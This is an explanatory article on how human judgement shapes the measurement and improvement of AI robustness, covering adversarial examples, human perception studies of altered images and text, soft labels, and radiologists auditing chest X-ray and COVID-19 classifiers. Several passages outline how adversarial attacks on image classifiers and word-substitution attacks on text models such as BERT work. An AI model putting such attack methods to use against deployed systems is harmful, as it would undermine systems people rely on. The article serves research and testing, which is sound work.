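# Human knowledge and human-in-the-loop tools in testing and improving the robustness of AI systems

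## What robustness is and where human judgement enters its measurement

Robustness is the extent to which an AI system continues to behave acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways. A program that recognises road signs in clear daylight photographs may fail on the same signs in fog or at dusk, and engineers cannot tell this from its accuracy on the clear photographs. Researchers have mostly treated robustness as an algorithmic problem of how to generate difficult inputs and how to train a model (the program that turns an input into an answer) to handle them. But people also do much of the work. They decide which changes matter and what the right answer is, look for failures that standard tests miss, and supply the knowledge that engineers use to repair them.

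Researchers distinguish between adversarial and natural robustness. Adversarial robustness concerns changes that somebody has chosen in order to cause a mistake. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the best-known example, in which a small sticker on a stop sign can lead a model to mistake the sign for a speed limit sign. An input made or chosen to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example. Natural robustness concerns conditions that nobody designed, such as blur, bad weather or a typing error. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, cites the case of Tesla's driving software taking the moon for a yellow traffic light. A change of either kind to an input is called a perturbation. When the data a model meets in use differ from the data it learned from, the difference is called a distribution shift.

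Natural perturbations are more likely in ordinary use, but Tocchetti and colleagues found that researchers had put little effort into defining them and a great deal into synthetic attacks. They also found that "robustness" is ill-defined. The general definition they report concerns errors in a model's internal parameters, while the two main branches of research they identify concern changes to its inputs.

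### A worst-case score

To measure robustness, a tester needs a rule that turns many answers into one number. A common rule looks at the worst case. For each input x, the tester fixes a set S(x) of changed versions that the system ought to handle. A version x' earns 1 if the model's answer f(x') equals the correct answer y*(x'), and 0 if it does not. The input then receives the lowest mark among its versions, and the score is the average of those lowest marks:

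robustness of f = average over x of [ minimum over x' in S(x) of (1 if f(x') = y*(x'), otherwise 0) ]

The idea of a set of allowed perturbations comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The paper requires any claim of robustness to start by stating exactly which manipulations the model should resist, and then judges the model by the worst of them. It scores the model with a loss, a graded penalty for wrong answers, whereas the formula above uses only 1 or 0.

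An invented example has a classifier and three photographs, of a stop sign, a speed limit sign and a give-way sign. S contains four versions of each photograph: the original, the scene in fog, the scene at dusk, and the sign with a sticker on it. The classifier may also answer "unreadable".

| Photograph | As taken | Fog | Dusk | Sticker | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
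| Speed limit sign | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Give-way sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is right on all three original photographs and on ten of the twelve versions (83%). Its worst-case score is one in three, because a photograph counts as correct only if the classifier is right on every version of it.

People's decisions can change the score even when the classifier stays the same. If the vehicle will run only by day, the engineers may remove dusk from S. The speed limit sign then scores 1, and the overall score rises to two in three. If the labellers also look again at the give-way sign and decide that the sticker hides so much of it that the correct label is "unreadable", as the classifier answered, the score rises to 100%. Relabelling can also lower the score. If a labeller judged the stickered stop sign unreadable, its 1 would become a 0. A robustness score is therefore of little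 use to a buyer who doesn't know S and the labelling rule.

A tester can check all four versions of a photograph, but the usual rule for digital images allows too many alterations to check. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, and allows any alteration that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. An attack program searches among these alterations. It starts from a small random change, works out which direction of change in each pixel would raise the model's loss, takes a step that way, brings any pixel that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats. This search can miss failures, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attacker, human or automated, can only lower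 it.

### Who supplies the correct answer

In the formula, y*(x') is the correct answer for the changed input, and usually nobody has recorded that answer. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the published definitions of a successful attack by what each compares with the model's answer on x'.

The "prediction change" definition compares the model's answer on the changed input x' with its answer on the original x. This needs no labels, but a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change counts as robust. The "corrupted instance" definition compares the model's answer on x' with the correct answer for x, which a labelled dataset already contains. Only the "error region" definition uses the correct answer for x' itself, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it because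 it alone guarantees that a counted failure is a real mistake. The three definitions agree when the model is right on the originals and no allowed change alters the true answer. Diochnos and colleagues showed, for a simple family of learning problems, that the definitions can give significantly different results when those conditions don't hold.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the recommended definition "typically not measurable", since changed inputs usually come without labels, and adopts the corrupted-instance definition instead. Testers who do the same are assuming that the original label is still correct after the attack, for example that an altered picture of a horse still shows a horse.

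Bartoldson and colleagues checked that assumption with people. Leading models were by then almost perfect on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, while the team's best model reached 74% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. From curves fitted to many training runs, they predicted that robustness would level off near 90% however much computing power went into training. They then ran a small human evaluation on the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that roughly 10% of the attacked data no longer fitted its original label, so human performance also levels off at about 90%. The estimate is rough, but it implies that a model that agreed with human observers on every picture would still lose about ten points on a benchmark that keeps the original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues propose changing S to allow only attacks that leave the picture true to its label.

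Hornischer proves a related limit. Suppose that "robust" means giving the same answer on every realistic image within some fixed distance, and that small steps through realistic images lead from any image to any other. If the model classifies one handwritten digit as a 2, it must also classify that image's near neighbours as 2, then their neighbours, and eventually every image. Only a model that gives the same answer for every image is robust in this sense. Hornischer grants that "relevantly similar" is not a precise notion and depends on context, including how safety-critical the use is. Scoring against y*(x') does not require a constant answer, since a model whose answers always match the correct ones scores 1 however wide S is. But someone must then judge where along the path the correct answer stops being 2.

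### Four things people contribute

People specify what counts as a failure when they choose S and y*. They also find failures, explain them and correct them. The same person may do all four tasks, but each requires different knowledge and tools.

Testers find some failures by checking slices, which are groups of inputs that share a describable property, such as stop signs in snow. Average accuracy can hide these failures. If 20 of 1,000 test photographs show signs in snow and a model gets all 20 wrong, its accuracy can still be 98%. An attack program tries only the changes that somebody has coded into it, so it can miss conditions such as snow that a person could think to test.

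To explain a set of failures is to identify their common cause. This is often a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task itself. In an example that Hornischer cites, a model appears to classify cows perfectly but then fails on cows outside their usual surroundings, because it has learned that grass predicts "cow". If every cow in the training data stands on grass, nothing in the data separates cows from grass. A person who knows that a cow on a beach is still a cow can see what has gone wrong.

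The standard way to correct failures is adversarial training, in which engineers find inputs on which the model fails and train it on them, typically by running an attack at every training step. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The method also depends on human choices, because engineers specify the set S from which the attack draws its examples and supply the labels on which the model trains. People can add their own inputs or point out features the model should ignore.

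### The survey by Tocchetti and colleagues

The survey already mentioned is the fullest attempt to assess how much of this human work researchers have examined. Its seven authors, Tocchetti and colleagues, work at Politecnico di Milano and TU Delft. They posted a preprint in 2022 and published the peer-reviewed version in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025.

They combined keywords into 156 queries and ran them on Google Scholar, Scopus, Semantic Scholar and Web of Science, which returned about 100,000 papers. Removing duplicates left 45,400, and keeping only work published since January 2012 left 35,800. They then inspected abstracts by hand and kept 1,800. Dropping papers on topics that appeared only once left 560 for systematic analysis. They summarised and discussed 380 papers according to the preprint, or "around 370" according to the journal text.

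The search keywords included "human-in-the-loop" (describing a process in which a person's judgement is a required step), "human computation" and "human knowledge", yet papers involving people were a minority. The survey excluded papers whose content required domain-specific expertise, such as healthcare, where one would expect experts to take part in testing. This exclusion weakens the result and makes the survey better evidence about general machine learning than about medicine.

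Tocchetti and colleagues' main finding about people is that many robustness methods depend on human work that researchers have largely not studied. For instance, some attacks on text models must follow rules that people wrote to keep the altered sentences realistic, but researchers had not investigated at length whether readers find the results realistic. Other methods train models on annotators' uncertainty about a label, the reasons annotators give for it, or an expert's view of which levels of perturbation matter. Tocchetti and colleagues argue that each method's success depends on people doing a task whose difficulties researchers have largely not examined. They point out that crowdsourcing research already offers ways to check the quality of such work and to write clearer instructions.

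In the survey's most distinctive proposal, Tocchetti and colleagues suggest using human knowledge to diagnose a model by comparing the features it uses with those people would expect it to use. The comparison would reveal that a model recognises cows by grass, even if every test photograph shows a cow in a field and every answer is correct. The usual way to prepare a model for unfamiliar data is instead to generate such data and train on them, which requires engineers to know roughly what the model will meet. Often they do not, because contracts or privacy rules may keep the real data from them, and the purpose of a system may shift after they have built it.

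The comparison takes three steps. First, engineers identify the model's features with an explanation method, commonly a saliency map, which shows the parts of an input that most affect the output. A map may highlight a patch of an image without showing whether its colour, texture or shape mattered, so the proposal is to have people attach named concepts to such patches. Next, someone collects the expected features from existing text collections, crowdsourcing tasks or games designed to draw out common knowledge. Finally, a person compares the two lists in an interactive tool, perhaps with automated reasoning to speed up the work.

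The proposal rests on an acknowledged assumption that a model whose features match human reasoning will also be more robust. A benchmark study cited in its own review gives reason for caution. The study compared methods for handling unfamiliar data and found no model that did consistently better on both robustness and agreement with human-expected features. The proposal also does not establish that people can judge a model's features reliably, which needs to be tested by experiment.

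The paper also calls for tools that fit into engineers' existing workflows: detailed taxonomies of perturbations for particular fields, shared records of the perturbations that specialists know about, software libraries that generate perturbations semi-automatically, and a bank of the questions engineers ask about robustness. To the authors' knowledge, nobody had studied the gap between research and practice in this area.

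The literature search ended in July 2022, so the counts and gaps describe research up to that date, although the journal version adds a short passage on generative models such as GPT-4. Later work describes people's roles more explicitly. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses people as providers of good data, as experts who state a field's requirements and known risks, and as evaluators. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) says an audit should state when a person must review a result and whether that person may correct it, reject it, approve continued operation or stop the system.

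## Human perception as the standard for altered images and text

A robustness test is unfair if a model must still give the original answer after an alteration has changed the correct one. This can happen with text as well as images, since changing a single word may turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. Bartoldson and colleagues consulted people only after the attack, but a tester can also ask people first and use their answers to decide which alterations a model must withstand.

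### Setting the range from experiments with people

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used human perception as the standard for vision systems in safety-critical products such as self-driving cars. Their rule is that a change to an image should not affect the system's decision if it doesn't affect a person's.

Hu and colleagues chose from 50 kinds of image alteration offered by two software libraries. According to a published checklist of computer-vision hazards, 45 of these could lead to a dangerous error. They then dropped alterations whose strength cannot vary smoothly and kept one for each hazard on the checklist. This left eight: brightness, contrast, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise (random speckle) and a change to the red, green and blue values.

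The settings of these alterations are a poor guide to what people see. Brightening a dark photograph can reveal a car, while brightening a bright one can hide it. Hu and colleagues therefore score how much the picture has changed to the eye. Their score, Δv, combines two existing measures of image quality. VSNR detects whether a change is visible at all, and VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. For an original x and an altered version x':

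Δv(x, x') = 0 if the change is invisible (by VSNR) or improves the picture (VIF above 1)

Δv(x, x') = 1 − VIF(x, x') otherwise

The team then ran an experiment with about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose "car" or "not car". The short exposure is meant to make the comparison with a machine fair. For each alteration, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. Five people judged each photograph, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

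Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where people became significantly less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals. The changes up to that point form the "human-tolerated range". They found a second limit in the same way for consistency, which is how often people gave the same answer for the altered photograph as for the original.

| Alteration | Limit for accuracy (Δv) | Limit for consistency (Δv) |
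|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People tolerate a great deal of blur but much less colour jitter. When contrast was altered, their answers began to change at 0.28, but their accuracy didn't drop until 0.77, presumably because new mistakes and lucky corrections cancelled out.

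The limits apply only to images like those used to estimate them. When the team re-estimated them from random subsets of the ImageNet photographs, they barely changed, so engineers can reuse them for new photographs from the same source. But the limit for frost was 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 0.84 on ImageNet. A company with different cameras or different objects to recognise would need a new experiment.

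### Checking a model against the two requirements

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that a model should be at least as accurate on images altered within the accuracy limit as on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, is that alterations within the consistency limit must not change the model's answer more often than very small alterations do. Engineers can check the second requirement on unlabelled images.

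Hu and colleagues illustrate both requirements with three photographs and six versions of them with altered brightness. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six versions. Its accuracy was one third on both sets, so it met the first requirement. It kept its original answer on all three of the mildest versions but on only five of the six overall, so it failed the second.

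This example also shows the weakness of requirements that compare a model only with itself. ResNet50 passed the first requirement while getting two thirds of the photographs wrong, so a buyer would still need to know its ordinary accuracy. Both requirements also use averages, unlike the worst-case score, so a model can fail on some altered images and offset those failures by doing well on others.

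In the full check, a program draws 200 batches of 50 photographs, alters them within the limit and calculates the model's average shortfall. The model passes if the shortfall is zero or less with 95% confidence:

shortfall + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under Gaussian noise. The shortfall of 0.0045 and the standard deviation of 0.0061 give 0.0145, so the model failed.

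None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at this level of confidence. They found this unsurprising, since nobody had trained the models on images covering the range of changes that humans tolerate. But the check is also very hard for a nearly perfect model to pass. With the same standard deviation, a model would have to score about one percentage point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones, and ResNet50 had less than half a point left to gain. How far a model's score fell is more informative than whether it passed. Six ImageNet models lost between 0.1 and 0.5 points under Gaussian noise, and seven CIFAR-10 models lost between 0.8 and 8 points when contrast changed.

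The method revealed things that existing benchmarks miss. On JPEG-compressed pictures, one CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven on a standard benchmark and second for correctness-preservation, but last for prediction-preservation because its answers changed more often than those of the other models. The corresponding ImageNet benchmark also covers a narrower range of noise, blur and frost than people tolerate, but a wider range of brightness, so some of its brightness tests can mislead people too.

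### What readers make of altered text

A small change to an image's pixel values can be invisible, but a reader can always see that a word has changed. Attack programs for text are therefore designed to preserve the meaning, usually by replacing words with synonyms until the classifier's output changes. Human readers have to judge whether the meaning is still the same.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether text altered by two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, kept its original meaning. The programs replace words to make a classifier change its answer, in this case whether a review is positive or negative. In one example, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's answer went from positive to negative. A tester using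 the original label would record the new answer as a failure, though many readers would agree with it.

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of program and dataset and collected ten ratings of each through Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the original and altered passages side by side and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

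*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, had reported more favourable results from its human study. People classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

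In a second task, participants saw a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews and judged which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. They identified 57% of the altered reviews as computer-altered, but also mislabelled 19% of the originals that way.

Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter limits on TextFooler. The program accepts a swap only if the words, and the whole sentences, have a high enough calculated similarity in meaning. The team asked people to rate pairs of words and then sentences produced under five different limits, and chose the limits at which people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also added a grammar checker. The new version's average ratings were 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18 on the three sets of reviews, and participants' accuracy in identifying altered texts fell to 58.8%.

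The attacks then mostly stopped working. Against BERT, a widely used language model at the time, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3% on business reviews, and from 85.0% to 13.9% and 86.6% to 10.6% on two sets of film reviews. Whether the classifier looks almost defenceless or fairly robust therefore depends on the definition of a fair alteration. The lower figures may overstate its robustness, because strict limits can also rule out rewordings that readers would accept. Readers' judgments are also an imprecise standard, since on average only about five of the ten judges chose the most common rating for an example.

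Morris and colleagues retrained BERT with 7,382 texts from the original TextFooler added to its training data, and separately with 825 better texts from the stricter version. Neither set significantly changed the model's robustness.

### A larger study of nine attacks

Before 2023, most human checks of text attacks involved one or two attacks and few participants. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined human judgements with automatic measures, concluded that most attack methods produce unnatural language and do not properly preserve the original label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about nine attacks that replace words, using more than 3,000 short reviews. They recruited 178 participants through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through a paid research platform. The participants included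 people with limited, professional and native English.

Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. For each text, they marked the sentiment as positive or negative, rated how clear the meaning was from 1 to 4, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more altered texts, first knowing only how many words the program had replaced, and then with the original alongside.

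| Participants' judgement | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment matches the recorded label | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| "Computer-altered" | 21.43% | 60.33% |
| Average clarity (1 to 4) | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original's. But participants also disagreed with the recorded label on about 11% of the unaltered texts. The alterations therefore account for roughly 17 percentage points, still enough to distort a robustness score badly.

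The average conceals large differences between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, participants chose the recorded label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. For four other attacks, the results did not differ significantly from those for original texts. TextFooler was one of the four, at 85.9%, despite its poor ratings in the study by Morris and colleagues. The two studies measured different things. A review can lose part of its meaning and still be obviously negative, and the correct sentiment label depends only on whether the review is positive or negative.

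It is less clear that testers should discard a text because it looks suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news or a phishing email has to convince a human reader as well as get past a filter, so an attack that readers notice poses little real threat. But they accept that the right criteria depend on the use. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated document and don't care that somebody has altered it to evade detection. Similarly, a classifier that labels an odd but plainly negative review as positive has still made a mistake. Testers should therefore discard texts whose correct label has changed, but should discard texts that merely look strange only if the intended use justifies it.

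### Training on people's disagreement

When people disagree about an image, dataset builders usually keep only the most popular label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, instead trained classifiers on all the votes. They asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes, and collected 511,400 judgements, or about 51 for each picture. A picture's "soft label" is the share of votes each class received, whereas an ordinary, or "hard", label assigns the picture entirely to one class.

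A classifier gives each class c a probability, p_model(c). Training on soft labels minimises the average over all pictures of this loss, where p_people(c) is the share of people who chose c:

loss = − sum over c of [ p_people(c) × log p_model(c) ]

Suppose 70% of people call a blurred picture a cat and 30% call it a dog. The table gives the loss for three possible predictions, using natural logarithms. With the hard label "cat", the loss depends only on the predicted probability of "cat".

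| Model's prediction | Loss with hard label "cat" | Loss with soft label 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 70% cat, 30% dog | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 70% cat, 1% dog, 29% truck | 0.36 | 1.63 |

With the hard label, the model does best by predicting "cat" with near-certainty, and it makes no difference whether the remaining probability goes to "dog" or "truck". With the soft label, the model reaches the lowest possible loss, 0.61, by matching people's votes exactly. The soft label therefore also records that the picture is ambiguous and that a dog is the plausible alternative.

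Peterson and colleagues trained eight designs of neural network separately on hard and soft labels and tested them on pictures increasingly unlike the training data. The hardest set contained related animals labelled with the original class names, such as zebras labelled "horse" and gazelles labelled "deer". Soft labels improved accuracy for every network on every test set, raising the average from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the hardest set. The gain in calibration was larger. Measured against the correct hard labels, the loss fell by 29% on ordinary pictures and by 38% on the hardest set, and the networks were much less confident when they were wrong. The paper also reports that soft labels made the networks more resistant to adversarial attacks.

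These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10 because people had labelled only the test pictures, which left 9,000 for each training run. In a further experiment, the team started from fully trained networks and compared human votes with substitutes that need less human labelling. One was mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels automatically. Another gave every picture in a class the same averaged votes. Human votes for the individual picture matched people's uncertainty most closely, but their advantage on new pictures was less consistent. In one network, mixup gave a lower loss than the soft labels (0.45 against 0.49), and the team got the best result (0.42) by drawing a fresh hard label from the human votes each time the network saw a picture. In another, the averaged class votes did as well as any method. Some of the benefit may therefore come from knowing which classes people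 confuse in general, which requires fewer judgements than collecting votes on every picture.

### Whether people are the right standard

If models already recognise altered images better than people do, a standard based on human performance may be too low. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who made 85,120 judgements in a darkened laboratory. The 17 sets of images included sketches, silhouettes, pictures repainted in the style of an artwork, and photographs with various amounts of noise or blur. As in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, each image appeared for 200 milliseconds before a mask replaced it. Participants chose among 16 categories.

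The best models were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets. Training on more images, sometimes hundreds of millions, produced the largest improvements and mattered more than the design of the network. These models date from 2021 or earlier, so the result shows only that some models had passed people on this measure by then. The participants also had only a fifth of a second to look at each image. People with more time may recognise images that the participants did not, and a standard for a task without time pressure should allow for that.

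Geirhos and colleagues also examined whether people and models failed on the same images. Two observers who are each 95% accurate will agree often simply because both are usually right. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images. The team therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

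The score is 0 when errors coincide as often as chance predicts and 1 when they coincide completely. Models of different kinds tended to fail on the same images, while people failed on different ones. A model can therefore beat people on average and still miss images that people find easy. These errors may matter most for a driver's safety, because nobody nearby expects them. Hu and colleagues' limits would catch only some of them, because each limit is an average over many photographs, and people may be unable to read one photograph inside it yet easily read another outside it.

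Resembling people in one respect does not guarantee robustness in others. Geirhos and colleagues tested five models with different amounts of adversarial training. Models with more of this training relied more on an object's shape and less on its texture, as people do. But they also coped worse with random noise and similar damage, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. These results count against the assumption in Tocchetti and colleagues' proposal that models using the features people expect will also be more robust.

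The comparison also depends on how the images were chosen. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it dropped suddenly, by 0.71 on average. The drop for the vision algorithms of the time was only 0.14 on the same images. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on features that the algorithms lacked. But when a later study let a machine choose the crops, a neural network showed a fairly large drop and people a small one. People and the network each had a sharp threshold on the images that had been selected to find it. A tester who starts only from images that people can barely recognise can therefore miss the point at which the model fails.

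## Radiologists auditing chest X-ray classifiers

Testing a medical classifier takes specialists. The participants in the experiments above could recognise a car or a negative review without special training, but most could not have said whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung or which marks on it are irrelevant to the diagnosis. The best-known case of specialist testing began when a radiologist looked through the images in a public dataset.

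### The chest drain

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) examined ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from one American hospital. Its disease labels came from text-analysis software run on the hospital's written reports. Oakden-Rayner looked at about 100 images from each class. He found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had chest drains, and that the lung often no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked. He questioned whether a model could learn anything from such labels except the appearance of the tubes. Radiologists know that the drain goes in after the diagnosis,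 so a model that relies on it will find patients whom doctors have already treated.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) then audited a classifier that another researcher had trained on this dataset. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner relabelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as "chest drain" or "no chest drain" so the team could score the two groups separately.

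They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. At a setting that raised false alarms on half of the X-rays without pneumothorax, the classifier missed 1% of the cases with drains and 15% of those without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain is at little risk from it, so the classifier did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

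The gap in AUC does not by itself prove that the classifier relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see and that radiologists often miss them too. Wrong labels may also have contributed. In his earlier review, Oakden-Rayner judged that only 60% of the "pneumothorax" labels were correct on images without drains. If the test set had the same share of wrong labels, and the classifier scored those images like any other healthy X-ray, an AUC of 0.95 on the genuine cases would appear as 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, the measured figure. This is an extreme assumption, and the 60% comes from a sample of 50 pneumothorax images, of which perhaps ten had no drain. Still, the true gap could be much smaller than 0.17.

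### How an average hides a failing group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use "hidden stratification" to mean that the data contain unrecognised subgroups that can affect a model's training, its measured performance and patient outcomes. In the terminology used above, these subgroups are unlabelled slices. An invented example shows why a test can miss them. Two classifiers are tested on chest X-rays from 1,000 patients with pneumothorax, 800 of whom already have a drain.

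| Patients | Number | Found by classifier A | Found by classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 784 (98%) | 720 (90%) |
| Without a drain | 200 | 116 (58%) | 180 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

A hospital that sees only the bottom row has no reason to prefer either classifier. In an emergency department, where new patients do not yet have drains, A would find 58 of every 100 cases and B would find 90.

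The failing group can be much smaller than this, as with the road signs in snow. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a cancer detector that finds 95% of cancers, as doctors do, but the 5% it misses could all be of one rare, aggressive type. Doctors are unlikely to make those same mistakes, because they put disproportionate effort into learning to recognise rare and dangerous diseases.

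### Three ways to find failing groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three methods, which differ in when the expert does the work.

In schema completion, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test data. The team tried this on a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. The classifier found 98.1% of the 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had labelled "subtle". A professional body could agree on such a list, and regulators could require results for every group on it. However, a full list can require too much labelling. One skin-disease dataset has more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, and many groups would contain too few cases to test. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon therefore suggest testing only groups that are both dangerous to miss and likely to be handled badly by the classifier because they are rare, poorly labelled or hard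 to see. The list is also limited by what the experts know, and a new treatment can make it out of date.

Error auditing exposed the problem with chest drains. An expert looks for patterns in the classifier's mistakes, and then only the groups that look suspicious are labelled. This takes less labour than labelling every group and can reveal a group nobody had thought to list, but it depends on the auditor noticing the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon accept that an audit finds only fairly large effects, those visible in the number of images a person can read. If a dangerous subtype accounts for 1% of a classifier's misses, an auditor who reads 100 misses will see about one example of it, which is too few to show a pattern.

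Noticing the chest drains was also one success by one auditor. The case doesn't show how many other failures he overlooked, since nobody had a complete list to compare with his findings. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in a classifier and counting how many an auditor finds. To learn whether another radiologist would have noticed the drains, they would need several people to audit the same mistakes independently.

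The remaining method, algorithmic measurement, uses a program to propose failing groups for an expert to inspect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a clustering program to group the test images by the classifier's internal representations, then compared the clusters' error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist who looked at both would probably have spotted the difference. The program did much worse on MURA, a set of arm and shoulder X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The team already knew that a classifier trained on MURA had an AUC of 0.98 for metal implants and only 0.76 for worn joints, but the two clusters contained similar shares of implants (29% and 26%) and of worn joints (12% and 8%). Clustering takes little expert time, but a radiologist who relied on it for MURA would have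 missed the large gap in performance between implants and worn joints.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

In 2020, many research groups reported that their models could accurately detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested this claim in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek were medical students working towards doctorates in computer science, so they had medical training but were not radiologists. Research groups usually published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models, so the team built a representative model and many variants of it. Their results therefore apply to a common way of building these systems, and a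 particular hospital product could behave differently.

The usual training data combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites with negative X-rays from ChestX-ray14, so any visible difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, predicted the diagnosis. For comparison, DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset from Spain's Valencia region, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays. They trained models on each dataset, then tested them on unused images from the same dataset and on images from the other.

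Models trained on the usual data did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Valencia images. Models trained in Valencia also did much worse on images from elsewhere, even though their positive and negative training images came from one region. The same drop appeared in simpler models and in models tested with stricter labels, which counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

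To find the cause, the auditors used saliency maps and a second program that redrew negative X-rays to look positive and vice versa. Both methods highlighted parts of the lungs, where the disease does appear, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The saliency maps also highlighted arrows drawn on the published images, as well as the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to assess COVID-19. Saliency maps don't show whether a region is medically relevant, so the auditors had to use medical knowledge to judge that.

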